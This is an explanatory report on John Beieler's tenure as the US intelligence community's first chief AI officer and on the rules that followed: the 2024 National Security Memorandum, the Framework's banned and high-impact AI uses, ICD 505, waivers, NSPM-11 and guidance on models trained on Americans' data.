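# John Beieler, First Chief AI Officer of the US Intelligence Community, and the 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI

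## What Beieler did and said as chief AI officer

John Beieler is an American political scientist and research manager who in 2024 became the first chief AI officer of the US intelligence community, the 18 government organisations that do intelligence work. He confirmed the appointment in a speech in Arlington, Virginia, on 4 April 2024, Federal News Network reported that day. In June the University of Maryland named him head of its Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), which does research for the Department of Defense. He was due to start on 23 September 2024. President Biden issued his National Security Memorandum on AI a month later, on 24 October, so Beieler did not carry it out as chief AI officer, though his name often comes up in connection with it.

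The date Beieler left government is unclear. The University of Maryland's *John Beieler Named Executive Director of UMD’s Applied Research Laboratory* (2024), a press release of 27 June, gives the start date of his new job, but neither it nor his biography page, the University of Maryland's *John Beieler*, gives an end date for his job at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). By February 2025 he was signing the letter in the annual report of ARLIS (2025) as its new executive director. That letter touches on AI ethics, quantum technology and supply chains. In his letter for the next report, from ARLIS (2026), he wrote that technology should enhance human judgement and not replace it. Neither letter mentions the memorandum, and he appears to have made no public comment on it since leaving government.

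### The intelligence community and the memorandum

Congress created ODNI in 2004 to make the country's intelligence organisations work together. ODNI still describes its core mission as harmonising the work of the 18 organisations, which officials call "elements". They include the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Most belong to larger departments with their own leaders, so an ODNI official who wants common rules has to persuade many people.

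Much of their work runs on national security systems, which US law defines as government information systems that serve intelligence, military command, weapons or code-making, or that handle classified information. Ordinary payroll software generally does not count. Rules for AI in the rest of government tend not to apply to these systems.

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set AI policy for the whole federal government. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, then issued rules on how agencies could use AI. Those rules applied only to agencies outside national security and intelligence, as a speaker explained on Lawfare, a site on national security law, the day after the memorandum came out. Section 4.8 of the order called for a separate memorandum to cover national security and intelligence, which the White House issued as the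 *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It called for the United States to lead the development of safe and trustworthy AI, use powerful AI for national security with suitable safeguards, and keep building international rules for the technology. A classified annex covered hostile uses of AI, among other things. A companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security (the Framework), set out the detailed rules for agencies, including limits on particular uses.

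In the annotated version of the memorandum that the think tank CNAS (2024) published on 25 October, Paul Scharre observed that much of it concerns the risk of falling behind competitors and the need for government to adopt AI faster. He therefore thought it significant that the memorandum included a line saying that AI systems without protections could cause harm even without malicious intent.

Some of the work went to Beieler's old office, with deadlines well after he left. National Security Council staff and ODNI had 90 days, until 22 January 2025, to review the government's intelligence priorities with foreign threats to American AI in mind. ODNI had 180 days, until late April, to list the most likely ways foreign actors could disrupt the AI supply chain.

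Ben Buchanan, the White House's AI adviser, told The Cipher Brief in *White House Top AI Advisor on Disinformation, China Threats* that the memorandum was due at the end of July 2024. If the White House had met that date, Beieler would have had about eight weeks in office to start carrying it out. The drafting overlapped with his time in office, and ODNI very likely saw drafts. But reports of his work that year don't mention him having any role in it, and when he talked to journalists that summer, he discussed the intelligence community's own directive on AI instead.

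### From forecasting unrest to ODNI

Beieler came to AI through political science. He studied at Louisiana State University and earned his doctorate at Penn State, where an interest in statistics led him to try machine learning on protests, coups and changes of leadership. Some of his early work forecast violence in Afghanistan by province, according to a 1 August profile and interview in The Washington Times (2024). He then worked as a data scientist at Caerus Associates, a consultancy, and as a researcher at a Johns Hopkins centre for language technology.

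MeriTalk (2024) reported that Beieler joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the part of ODNI that pays outside teams to do risky research, in 2017. He led the creation of two programmes there. BETTER, short for Better Extraction from Text Towards Enhanced Retrieval, was about extracting the information an analyst needs from large amounts of text. SAILS, short for Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems, was about the problem of models leaking information.

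A machine-learning model retains traces of the examples it learns from. Someone who can only send the model inputs and read its outputs may be able to reconstruct parts of the training data, work out the data's overall statistics, or test whether a particular record was in the set. Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (2019) lists all of these attacks and describes the programme's goal as models that would not reveal sensitive information even when attacked. Researchers were to study speech and images as well as text, according to MeriTalk's *IARPA Sets Proposers Day Session for Two AI Related Programs*. Such leaks are a danger for a spy agency because its training data may be secret or may concern people with a legal right to privacy.

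The university's biography calls Beieler crucial to establishing AI assurance and security as a field inside the intelligence community. The university is his employer, and employers' biographies tend to be generous. But his work on SAILS does mean that he had spent time on how AI models fail about five years before he had to help write rules for them.

Beieler, a career official, became ODNI's director of science and technology in July 2019 and assistant director of national intelligence in June 2023. The job made him science adviser to the Director of National Intelligence and already covered AI, high-performance computing, microelectronics and new ways of buying technology. He took on the title of chief AI officer in addition to these duties.

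### The council and the first directive

As chief AI officer, Beieler worked mainly through a council of chief AI officers from all 18 elements, which he chaired and which reported directly to Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence. Federal News Network reported that by his April speech the council had been meeting every two weeks for two months, so it began around the start of February. In late March, OMB told federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers by 27 May. MeriTalk linked Beieler's appointment to that policy, which had come out a week earlier, and both were part of the same push within the administration, but the council was already meeting before the policy came out.

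Beieler told The Washington Times that the council had grown out of a gathering of machine-learning specialists within the spy agencies more than five years earlier. ClearanceJobs (2024), in its report on the April speech, traces the community's AI work to 2018, when Sue Gordon, then ODNI's second-ranking official, launched an initiative called Augmenting Intelligence using Machines (AIM). Beieler described the governing body as new in 2024. Its members shortened "chief AI officer" to CAIO and pronounced it "chow".

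The council's largest task was the first intelligence community directive on AI, a standing instruction from the Director of National Intelligence to every element. The agencies had previously set their own limits, guided by ethical principles from 2020 that advised them to respect the law and to be transparent and accountable.

Beieler described the planned directive on 8 May 2024 at an AI expo in Washington run by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation. The Washington Times (2024) reported the next day that the directive would give all 18 agencies the same minimum standards. It would start at a very high level. He said ODNI did not want to be "dictatorial", "because we're still figuring a lot of this stuff out." He gave no deadline. The White House, Congress and each of the agencies were giving their views on the text.

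Less of this was Beieler's own doing than his title might suggest. A defence law that Biden signed in December 2023 already required the intelligence community to write AI rules, so some kind of directive was coming whoever held the post. The rules had to include minimum guidelines for how well models perform and a way to track how far agencies depended on them. Agencies would also have to document the data behind their models and the capabilities they bought from outside firms, and they needed guidance on using models that somebody else had trained.

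The council did not draft the directive either. Michaela Mesquite was acting chief of ODNI's AIM group, which by then oversaw AI across the community. In DefenseScoop's *IC preparing its own tailor-made artificial intelligence policy*, she explained that a separate ODNI policy team writes such documents behind closed doors, and that her group gave it ideas and expertise. She said the directive had to come first because more specific standards and guidance would depend on it. This evidence suggests that Beieler's role was to chair the council, where the 18 agencies worked out what they could accept, and to speak for the effort in public.

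Beieler gave more detail about the directive in the interview of 1 August. He said it would require each element to have robust procedures for testing and evaluating its AI, robust documentation, and standards for protecting civil liberties and privacy. It would also cover monitoring models after deployment. These are all rules about how to check a system, and in the interview he named no use of AI that agencies would have to give up. The prohibitions came in October, in the White House's Framework.

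He also expected the rules to survive the coming presidential election because, he said, they were good practice for intelligence agencies "regardless of [the] political landscape." This was a reasonable argument, since a president of either party would want to know whether an agency's AI works. But he was talking about the directive, and the memorandum was in a weaker position. Roll Call's *Biden's AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024), published a week before the vote, reported that the Republican platform promised to repeal the executive order behind the memorandum. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the reporter that a Trump administration would probably "just pull the plug" on the memorandum too. The same article noted that both parties broadly agreed that national security agencies needed AI, so the dispute was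 over the terms.

Haines's office finished the directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, on 17 January 2025, after Beieler had left and three days before Trump took office. Trump replaced the memorandum with his own on 5 June 2026. EPIC, a privacy group, criticised the change in the title of *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

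The council was also updating the intelligence community's AI strategy. Beieler wanted "one consolidated viewpoint" on what mattered in AI for the intelligence agencies (Petersen, 2024, *ODNI's John Beieler Assumes Chief AI Officer Role*). Little else about the update became public while he was in office.

In his April speech, Beieler said analysts needed to understand their tools, especially how they fail. Technical staff were so scarce that agencies poached them from one another, so he wanted to retrain existing employees as well as recruit, and he encouraged people with degrees in the social sciences and liberal arts to apply. He asked for closer work with companies, "more than just buying the widget", and pointed to a new agreement between ODNI and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. In August he joked to The Washington Times that AI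 is a "team sport", in which he included lawyers and purchasing officials as well as machine-learning researchers.

### His views on where AI stood

In an interview that The Washington Times (2024) published on 25 July, Beieler said that nobody was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can understand and carry out tasks as well as people can. He added that the field had "blown past things like the Turing Test quietly". In that test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine must pass for a human in written conversation. For decades, many people treated it as the standard for machine thought. In Beieler's view, machines had passed it without anyone seriously concluding that computers were sentient.

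Beieler said there was no good, consistent way to compare models overall. Some wrote code well but struggled to answer questions, he said, and others did the reverse. The newspaper gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored in the 88th percentile on the law school admissions test, while the model before it reached only the 40th. On the writing part of the Graduate Record Examinations, the two did about equally well. Beieler wanted a "much more robust" research effort on testing because intelligence agencies had to decide which models to deploy and which to adapt, and they could not choose well without knowing what each one was good at.

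His two points are in some tension, because if the tests were that poor, his confidence that AGI was far off had to rest on expert impression. He also made that judgement in July 2024, and AI has advanced a long way since. AFCEA's *Promoting Faith in AI for National Security* reports that by April 2026 a Pentagon tool open to the intelligence agencies had produced 100,000 AI agents, programs that can be chained together to carry out whole workflows.

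Beieler said the intelligence community saw more opportunity than threat in AI. He also called the community "a little bit paranoid by nature" and said it was watching for hallucinations, the false answers that models produce. It was also studying how adversaries might combine AI with biotechnology and agriculture.

He was equally positive about the American lead, though more careful. In the August interview he credited it to strong research laboratories and universities, government money that absorbs early risk, and the country's ability to attract foreign talent, including people who had become leading figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought censorship slowed authoritarian rivals down, because their researchers also had to solve the hard problem of stopping a model from offending the government. But he gave no figures for the lead and acknowledged that it was difficult to assess. He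 said that software changes much faster than factories do, so one side could be ahead one day and the other the next, and the United States could not become complacent.

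## What the chief AI officers do and where their authority comes from

When Avril Haines made Beieler chief AI officer, no statute provided for the job. The officials on his council had a slightly firmer legal basis, because in 2022 Congress had told every element of the intelligence community to put one senior person in charge of AI. The White House issued the Framework in October 2024, Haines issued ICD 505 in January 2025, and Congress addressed the subject again that December. President Trump rescinded the Framework in June 2026, which complicated ICD 505 because the directive had taken its minimum rules from the Framework.

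### The statute

The main law is section 3334m of the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, which Congress wrote in three instalments.

An act of 23 December 2022 made the Director of National Intelligence responsible for AI policy across the intelligence community. The policies had to "accelerate and increase the adoption" of AI and be consistent with ODNI's ethical principles. The head of each element had to name a senior official, then called an element lead, to coordinate its AI work, including purchasing, staffing and funding. The leads had to meet the Director regularly, and the council that Beieler chaired may have grown out of those meetings.

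The act of 22 December 2023 gave the Director one year to write policies that had to include a shared vocabulary, conditions for retraining or retiring a model, ways to hold vendors to performance targets, and rules on when to test a model against deliberate attack. Twenty-six days after the deadline, Haines signed ICD 505, which left some of the required work for later. For instance, the act required minimum standards for documenting synthetic training data, and the directive left the community's chief data officer to write them.

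The third act, dated 18 December 2025 (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025), renamed the element leads "chief artificial intelligence officers" and gave the IC chief AI officer duties in law for the first time. One was to set standards for testing models in proportion to their risk, with benchmarks for common tasks such as machine translation and object recognition. The benchmarks had to cover safety, fairness and lawfulness as well as performance. Another duty was to set standards for secure computing environments where elements could try out a model before buying it. The testing standards addressed a problem Beieler had raised in July 2024, that nobody had a good, consistent way to compare models, but he had left the job by the time the duty became law.

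The same act required each element's chief AI officer to adopt a policy on sharing code and models with other elements that could reuse them. The community's chief information officer, working with the IC chief AI officer, has until 18 December 2026 to identify the systems most worth sharing.

But Congress gave these duties to the IC chief AI officer without creating the post. The act assigns the testing standards to that officer "or any officer designated by" the Director. In July 2026, Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) noted that the position still did not exist in statute. The House Intelligence Committee had just passed a bill that would establish it within ODNI and make the officer the Director's chief adviser on AI. Unless a similar provision becomes law, a Director could probably drop the title and give most of the work to someone else.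 The element posts are more secure because only Congress can remove the requirement to have them.

### The officers in the elements

The Framework required each agency it covered to have a chief AI officer and an AI Governance Board within 60 days, by 23 December 2024. The board, made up of senior leaders, would settle AI questions that involved several parts of the agency. The board was the newer requirement for intelligence agencies, because the 2022 act already required a senior official for AI.

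ICD 505 then gave element heads 30 days, until 16 February 2025, to tell the IC chief AI officer in writing whom they had chosen. The person needed authority to speak for the element on AI and enough knowledge to do the work. He or she also had to know what the element was building and buying, and understand privacy, civil liberties and unintended bias. An agency that already had a chief AI officer under Executive Order 14110 could give the same person both roles.

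The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which works with satellite imagery and maps, made Mark Munsell its chief AI officer when he already ran its data and digital innovation directorate. Defense Daily's *Munsell Adds Chief AI Officer To Job Portfolio At NGA* reported that the move formalised the position and raised it to the agency's senior levels. The duties NGA listed included a pilot scheme to accredit AI models for reliability and safety, and a training and certification course for everyone who writes or uses the agency's AI. The officer would also sit on the community's council and work with other agencies to share computing resources and cut costs.

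Michelle Aten took over in October 2025, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Michelle Aten*. She previously led digital innovation and AI at the CIA's centre for weapons and counterproliferation.

ODNI is one of the 18 elements, so it needs an officer for its own AI as well as one for the whole community. An undated biography from the National Cryptologic Foundation describes Shari Rozen as ODNI's chief data and AI officer. That title fits the in-house job better than Beieler's former community-wide job, but the biography doesn't confirm which one she holds.

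### How ICD 505 divided the work

The signed directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, made the IC chief AI officer responsible for common rules and left most decisions about particular systems to the IC's elements, such as the CIA. The officer set the community's direction on AI and was responsible for carrying out the directive. An element could start using a new tool through its own approval process, without the officer's approval, and chose how often to test its systems. It could also waive a required safeguard, as long as it reported the waiver within three days.

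| Question | Who decided | Who else had a part |
|---|---|---|
| What limits and safeguards applied across the community? | IC chief AI officer | The council, and the civil liberties officer where privacy or civil liberties were involved |
| How could elements use AI trained on, or analysing, data about Americans? | IC chief AI officer | Chief data officer and civil liberties officer |
| How should elements document training data? | Chief data officer | IC chief AI officer and the council of data officers |
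| Could a model give away classified data? | Element chief AI officer | IC chief AI officer, who wrote guidelines and reconciled conflicting answers |
| Was a given AI right for a given job? | The element, through its own process | Element chief AI officer, who oversaw the element's AI |
| Could staff attack the element's own AI, for example to test it? | Element chief AI officer | Nobody named |

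The question about classified data probably had the largest everyday effect. Each element's officer had to judge whether an AI had a "reasonable potential" to reveal or recreate classified material it had been exposed to. If it did, its output normally took the highest classification of anything in that material. A translation model exposed to one top-secret file might therefore produce top-secret translations of newspaper articles, unless existing guidance allowed a lower marking. If the officer found no such potential, staff classified the output as if it had been produced without AI. Beieler's SAILS programme had studied this kind of leak, which is hard to rule out. Because two elements could reach opposite answers about similar models, the directive called for the IC chief AI officer to reconcile them.

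The IC chief AI officer chaired the council, where the element officers advised, argued and shared what worked. The council could not make decisions itself, but the chair had to consult it before setting the community's risk rules or deciding what elements should record about their models. Nine other officials advised the council, including the chief financial officer and the head of counterintelligence.

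Outside the council, the IC chief AI officer had to keep guidance consistent with that of the chief information officer, who runs the community's shared technology, and of the chief data officer. ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer had a broader role, working on any guidance that touched Americans' data, receiving copies of waivers, and reporting to the Director on AI oversight at least once a year. The directive mostly used the word "coordinate" for these arrangements, and it did not give the civil liberties officer a veto. The Attorney General's guidelines on information about Americans were a firmer check, because they overrode the IC chief AI officer's guidance on analysing such data wherever the two conflicted.

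Only the directive's risk rules applied to free public tools that an element used unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. Trials of a product before purchase were fully exempt. It was less clear how to treat a public model that an agency had copied onto a classified network. In the December 2025 act, Congress required the Director to apply the community's AI policies to such models as far as possible.

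### What Beieler described and what Haines signed

The signed directive includes most of what Beieler had promised in 2024, from testing to privacy protection, and also requires periodic audits. It leaves much to each element, consistent with his remark that ODNI did not want to be dictatorial.

Beieler had not described the risk rules in ICD 505. The directive required the IC chief AI officer to set up a risk management framework for the whole community, which had to include at least the restrictions on AI uses and the required safeguards from the memorandum and the Framework. IC elements also had to assess the impact of their AI in line with those two documents. Neither had been released when Beieler described the directive, so he could not have been referring to their final rules.

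The IC chief AI officer could add restrictions after consulting the council, but no clause let that officer remove any. The minimum restrictions therefore depended on two White House documents, both of which a new president could withdraw without asking ODNI or Congress.

### The rules under Trump

After Trump took office on 20 January 2025, ODNI first made small changes to the directive, which it called technical amendments, to match his orders on diversity programmes. The original directive had given the community's diversity chief a part in checking compliance with discrimination law and reducing unintended bias. The amended version, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), removed that official's role but kept the ban on unlawful discriminatory bias. It also kept the references to Biden's memorandum and one to Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked on his first day. The intelligence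 agencies formally remained under Biden's rules for more than sixteen months of Trump's presidency.

That ended on 5 June 2026, when Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance". It also gave the Committee on National Security Systems and OMB 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems after consulting the heads of relevant intelligence elements.

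The committee deals mainly with the security of those systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out how the committee works and the NSA director's role in it. NSPM-11 called for a policy as consistent as appropriate with OMB's rules for the rest of government. Those rules, from April 2025, require chief AI officers and governance boards, so the new policy could well bring the boards back. NSPM-11 itself does not mention chief AI officers. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties.

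It is unclear whether the committee and OMB met the deadline, or whether ODNI has revised ICD 505. NSPM-11 required intelligence agencies to bring their own policies into line once the new guidance was out, so the two are connected, and to review those policies every year after that. It also required the Director and the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, to submit standard methods for testing AI by 3 October. This task overlaps with the testing standards Congress had assigned to the IC chief AI officer less than six months earlier.

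### The dispute over NSPM-11

The White House said earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" and left agencies dependent on single vendors, while rival countries pressed ahead with little concern for oversight. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described a second aim, to protect the systems from foreign theft and manipulation. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed.

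NSPM-11 gives no example of a project that the old rules held up. They plausibly slowed some, since one model could need an impact assessment, an audit and an entry in a register. But the 2022 act and ICD 505 both stated that their purpose was faster adoption, and adoption had not stopped. The Pentagon's 100,000 AI agents, for instance, date from when the Biden rules were still in place. Nobody has published figures showing how much faster the agencies could have adopted AI without the rules.

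EPIC argued that NSPM-11 affirmed constitutional rights and privacy law without meaningfully protecting them. This criticism has some merit. Agencies already had to obey the Constitution, so the Framework was useful mainly for its specific prohibitions and safeguards, and Trump rescinded those about three months before their replacement was due. But NSPM-11 ordered that replacement, along with testing and security measures, and it bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". How much protection the agencies' critics have lost depends on what the new policy contains.

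Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations took a position between the two. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, they praised parts of the memo, found others lacking, and set out what Congress should do next. Turning to Congress makes sense because a president cannot rescind a statute.

### What is still in force

All of section 3334m remained in force after NSPM-11. Each element must have a chief AI officer, and the Director must keep policies on testing, documentation and monitoring that are consistent with the community's ethical principles or their successors. The section does not list forbidden uses. In 2025 Congress separately ordered the Chinese app DeepSeek off the community's national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security, but the broader prohibitions came from the Framework.

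ICD 505 probably survived, though its status is harder to determine. It is based on the National Security Act, the 2022 act and Executive Order 12333, the long-standing order on intelligence activities, and it does not list the memorandum among its authorities. It also covers work that Congress requires somebody to do. However, it states that it advances the memorandum's goals, so it could count as "associated guidance", in which case Trump rescinded it too.

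Even on that reading, its minimum risk rules may no longer be in force. A lawyer could argue that ICD 505 adopted the Framework's restrictions as they stood in January 2025, so they bind the elements until ODNI changes the text. Another could reply that a directive cannot keep rules in force after the President has withdrawn them. In practice the second view would probably prevail, because element heads answer to the President and he has told them to move faster. The IC chief AI officer could use the power to add restrictions to reinstate the old ones, but would need the Director's support.

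### Beieler's successors

Alli Curran held Beieler's old post, IC chief AI officer, in November 2026, according to ODNI's *Leadership*. Her start date is not public. On 1 April 2026, ODNI's website listed Amaryllis Fox Kennedy as deputy director for policy and capabilities. By 9 June, ODNI's *Deputy DNI, Policy and Capabilities* named Curran as both deputy director and IC chief AI officer. She therefore became deputy director in those ten weeks. The chief AI officer post is separate, so she may have taken it at the same time or earlier.

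It is unclear who did the job between Beieler and Curran. The post has had a lower profile since Beieler left. In July 2026, about a month after Curran's name had appeared on ODNI's website, Federal News Network wrote in its report on the House bill that it was unclear whether anyone was filling the role.

Curran is a chemist who did forensic research at the FBI and later worked on emerging technology at the White House under two administrations. Like Beieler, she holds the AI post while running science and technology at ODNI, and chairs the council he used to chair. She also has the deputy director's job.

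Curran's boss, Jay Clayton, also has a second job. He became Director of National Intelligence on 3 August 2026, and two months later Duster (2026) reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* that Trump had chosen him to lead the White House's new "Super Intelligence Force", which coordinates the government's dealings with AI. ICD 505 makes advising the Director on AI the IC chief AI officer's first duty, so Curran's advice now goes to the person coordinating AI policy for the whole government.

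## Which uses of AI were banned or restricted

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which President Trump later rescinded, prohibited nine uses of AI and put conditions on a larger number. Breaking Defense pointed out in *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* (2024) that outright bans were rare. More often, an agency could proceed after completing a long checklist.

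### How agencies sorted their uses of AI

Each agency had to review every existing or planned use of AI on its national security systems and decide which category it belonged to. Trials of a product before purchase, controlled tests and most research were exempt. Autonomous weapons came under a separate Pentagon directive.

No precaution could make a use on the prohibited list acceptable. Liang (2024) noted in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that waivers did not apply to these uses either.

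If a use was not prohibited, the agency had to determine whether it was high-impact. The general definition covered AI whose output was "a principal basis for a decision or action" that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, democratic values, human or civil rights, civil liberties, privacy or safety.

The Framework also listed seven activities and presumed a use of AI to be high-impact if the AI "controls or significantly influences" the outcome of any of them. This test was easier to meet than the "principal basis" test. For example, a program that supplies one of three reasons for refusing someone asylum has probably influenced the refusal significantly, even if it is not a principal basis for it. The Framework gave no procedure for rebutting the presumption, so agencies probably had to devise their own.

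The Framework had a separate category for AI that affected federal personnel, including soldiers, civilian employees and people with a job offer. The category applied when the AI's output was a "significant basis" for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on them. The Framework presumed that AI met this test if it influenced hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal, performance ratings or medical diagnoses. A tool could be in both this category and the high-impact one.

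The Framework encouraged but did not require agencies to apply the safeguards to AI uses outside the categories. A program that translates foreign newspapers for an analyst's background reading would normally be one such use.

### The rules that mattered most to intelligence work

On several subjects the Framework banned one use of AI and allowed a closely related one with safeguards.

| Subject | Prohibited | High-impact, so allowed with safeguards |
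|---|---|---|
| Watching people | Profiling, targeting or tracking people based solely on their exercise of legal rights, such as free speech | Classifying someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, to inform decisions that could affect their safety, liberty, job or rights |
| Biometrics, such as faces and fingerprints | Inferring religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, politics or similar traits from biometrics alone | Identifying or tracking people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action |
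| Immigration | Letting AI make the final decision on a person's status | Letting AI significantly influence that decision |
| Intelligence analysis | Issuing AI-only reports without a sufficient warning to readers | Using AI as the sole means of producing finished analysis |

An agency could use a camera system to look for a known man in a crowd, but not to guess his religion from his face. A related ban covered AI that detects people's emotions, except for "a lawful and justified reason", such as the health of government staff who had consented.

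The rule on labelling people as threats applied to any individual, so it protected foreigners as well as Americans. Some other rules were narrower. The Framework included a list of sensitive activities taken from OMB's rules for civilian agencies, such as facial recognition and social media monitoring. These were presumed high-impact only if they took place in the United States, affected Americans or had a bearing on immigration.

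Agencies could send policymakers analysis produced solely by AI only if it was clearly labelled as such. For example, an agency broke the ban if it sent them a model's summary of intercepted messages with no contribution from an analyst and no such label. Even with a label, if the summary was finished intelligence, meaning analysis ready for decision-makers, the use was presumed high-impact and needed every safeguard.

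The ban covered reports of any kind, but the high-impact entry included only finished analysis. A labelled AI-only report of raw material might therefore avoid both, in which case it would be high-impact only if it met the general definition. The Framework also didn't specify how much an analyst had to contribute before a report no longer counted as solely AI-produced.

### The required safeguards

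Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start applying the safeguards to high-impact AI, including AI already in service.

Agencies had to begin with a risk and impact assessment that identified the AI's purpose, expected benefits and potential risks. The assessment was also supposed to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. Agencies had to examine the quality of the data behind the model, and if a vendor would not share its training data, they needed a sufficient description of it. The Framework told agencies not to use the AI if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks.

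Next, the agency had to test the system in realistic conditions to confirm that it worked as intended and that the agency had reduced the risks enough. If the system failed, the agency could not put it into service. Someone not directly involved in building the system then had to evaluate it for the planned use, though only "to the extent practicable".

Agencies also had to look for unlawful discrimination and harmful bias, such as by checking whether a model was less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. Operators needed training in the specific tool, its limits and its likely failures. Another safeguard addressed automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer without thinking it through.

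Once the AI was running, a human had to be accountable for the decisions it informed, and the agency had to give staff a way to report unsafe or prohibited uses. The agency also had to keep monitoring and testing the system, and people had to review periodically whether its risks and benefits had changed.

AI that affected federal personnel had to meet additional requirements on top of all these. Agencies had to consult the workforce, tell individuals about the AI and obtain their consent, in each case "as appropriate". They also had to tell employees when AI had informed a decision against them, such as the loss of access to classified information, and let them appeal to a human where practicable.

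### Waivers

A chief AI officer could waive one or more safeguards for a specific AI application. The officer first had to assess the risks of that system in its particular setting and find in writing that the safeguard would do one of the following:

- increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety
- create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations"
- cause exceptionally grave damage to national security.

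The first ground covered safeguards that could themselves do harm. For example, checking a model for ethnic bias might require an agency to collect data on people's ethnicity that it would not otherwise hold. The second ground was the loosest, because the Framework did not define "unacceptable" or "critical".

A waiver lasted up to one year, and the officer could renew it any number of times. The officer had to review every waiver annually and reassess it if circumstances changed significantly. The officer could revoke a waiver at any time, and could not delegate the power to grant one. Before granting a waiver, the officer had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials". Read literally, this let the officer consult those other officials instead. Agencies had to report and count their waivers.

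### An invented example: ranking possible insider threats

In an invented example, an intelligence agency with 5,000 employees wants a tool that ranks them by how likely they are to leak secrets. The tool runs on a classified network and uses records of downloads, printing, building access and foreign travel.

The agency first checks the list of prohibited uses. The list does not ban ranking employees, but it would ban some versions of the tool. The tool could not flag people solely because they had attended lawful protests. If it scanned messages for signs of anger, the ban on detecting emotions would apply unless the agency could show that catching leakers was a lawful and justified reason.

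The tool is presumed high-impact because a high ranking significantly influences whether investigators treat someone as an insider threat. Leaving the decision to investigators does little to change this, since significant influence is enough. If a ranking could also lead to someone losing a job or a promotion, the tool belongs in the personnel category too.

The agency then compares the tool with its existing security checks and tests it on old records. The tool flags 100 employees, three of whom had leaked secrets. The agency has to decide whether catching those three justifies investigating 97 innocent people, and investigators need to know that most of the people they investigate will have done nothing wrong. The bias check might show that the tool flags employees with relatives abroad too often because they travel more. An evaluator from outside the development team reviews the results.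 If employees lose access to secrets because of the tool, the agency must tell them that AI played a part.

Suppose that secrets start leaking before the tests are finished. The security office asks the chief AI officer to waive realistic testing for three months, arguing that waiting would be an unacceptable impediment to a critical operation. The officer must decide personally and put the reasons in writing. Saving money would not be a sufficient reason. If the officer agrees, the waiver lifts only the testing requirement. Investigators still need training, people still have to make the decisions, and the agency still can't target anyone solely for protesting.

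### Models trained on Americans' data

The Framework left open the legal question of whether buying a foundation model counts as collecting its training data. Foundation models are AI systems usable for many tasks, and companies train them on enormous amounts of varied text that includes information about Americans. Executive Order 12333, and the guidelines that the Attorney General approves for each agency under it, limit how agencies collect, keep, search and share such information. If buying a model counted as collection, all of those limits might apply to the purchase.

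Government lawyers answered the question in four pages of interim guidance. The White House withheld the guidance when it released the memorandum, then published it in November 2024 after The New York Times asked about it, according to Savage in *Spy agency memo sets rules for artificial intelligence, Americans’ private data*. Joshua Geltzer, the National Security Council's top legal adviser, oversaw the work. He told the newspaper that the lawyers worried that applying the privacy rules at the time of purchase would severely limit experiments with AI.

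The *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance Regarding the Acquisition and Use* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, said that acquiring a model did not generally count as collecting its training data. An agency "acquired" a model when it had access on different terms from the general public, for example by running a copy on government computers. Acquisition might still count as collection if the agency could access the original training data and had the authority and intention to do so.

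The rules were stricter once an agency added its own information about Americans, either by fine-tuning the model (training it further) or by connecting it to a database. In both cases the Attorney General's guidelines applied. If the information came from surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the agency was also supposed to coordinate with the Justice Department and ODNI first.

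Under the guidance, an agency was also presumed to have collected information about an American if an analyst obtained it by prompting a model, the agency did not already hold it, and the analyst copied, saved or used it. Agencies were asked to consider recording prompts designed to return information about Americans, but did not have to. The guidance did not authorise agencies to share with one another models trained on their own intelligence.

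In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman (2026) supports the rule on buying models but argues that the rule on fine-tuning doesn't work. Feldman, a Yale law student who says conversations with Geltzer inspired the article, uses the Defense Department's guidelines as the test case. They allow agencies to keep unevaluated information about Americans for at most five years. An agency can delete a document from a database, but it has no reliable way to remove that document's influence from a trained model without retraining it, and might have to discard the whole model. Treating every prompt as a search of the training data would create similar problems, because searches of unevaluated data need written justification. Feldman expects cautious agencies to give up on building their own models and buy commercial ones they cannot inspect.

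The point about deletion is convincing, but Feldman's conclusion that agencies "will be unable to train or fine-tune models internally" seems too strong. The strict rules apply only when the guidelines cover the new training data. Defense Llama, Feldman's own example of a model already on classified networks, was trained on military doctrine, humanitarian law and intelligence guides, which are unlikely to contain much personal information. Models also sometimes repeat passages from their training data, as Feldman acknowledges, so a fine-tuned model can expose private information even though it stores no documents.

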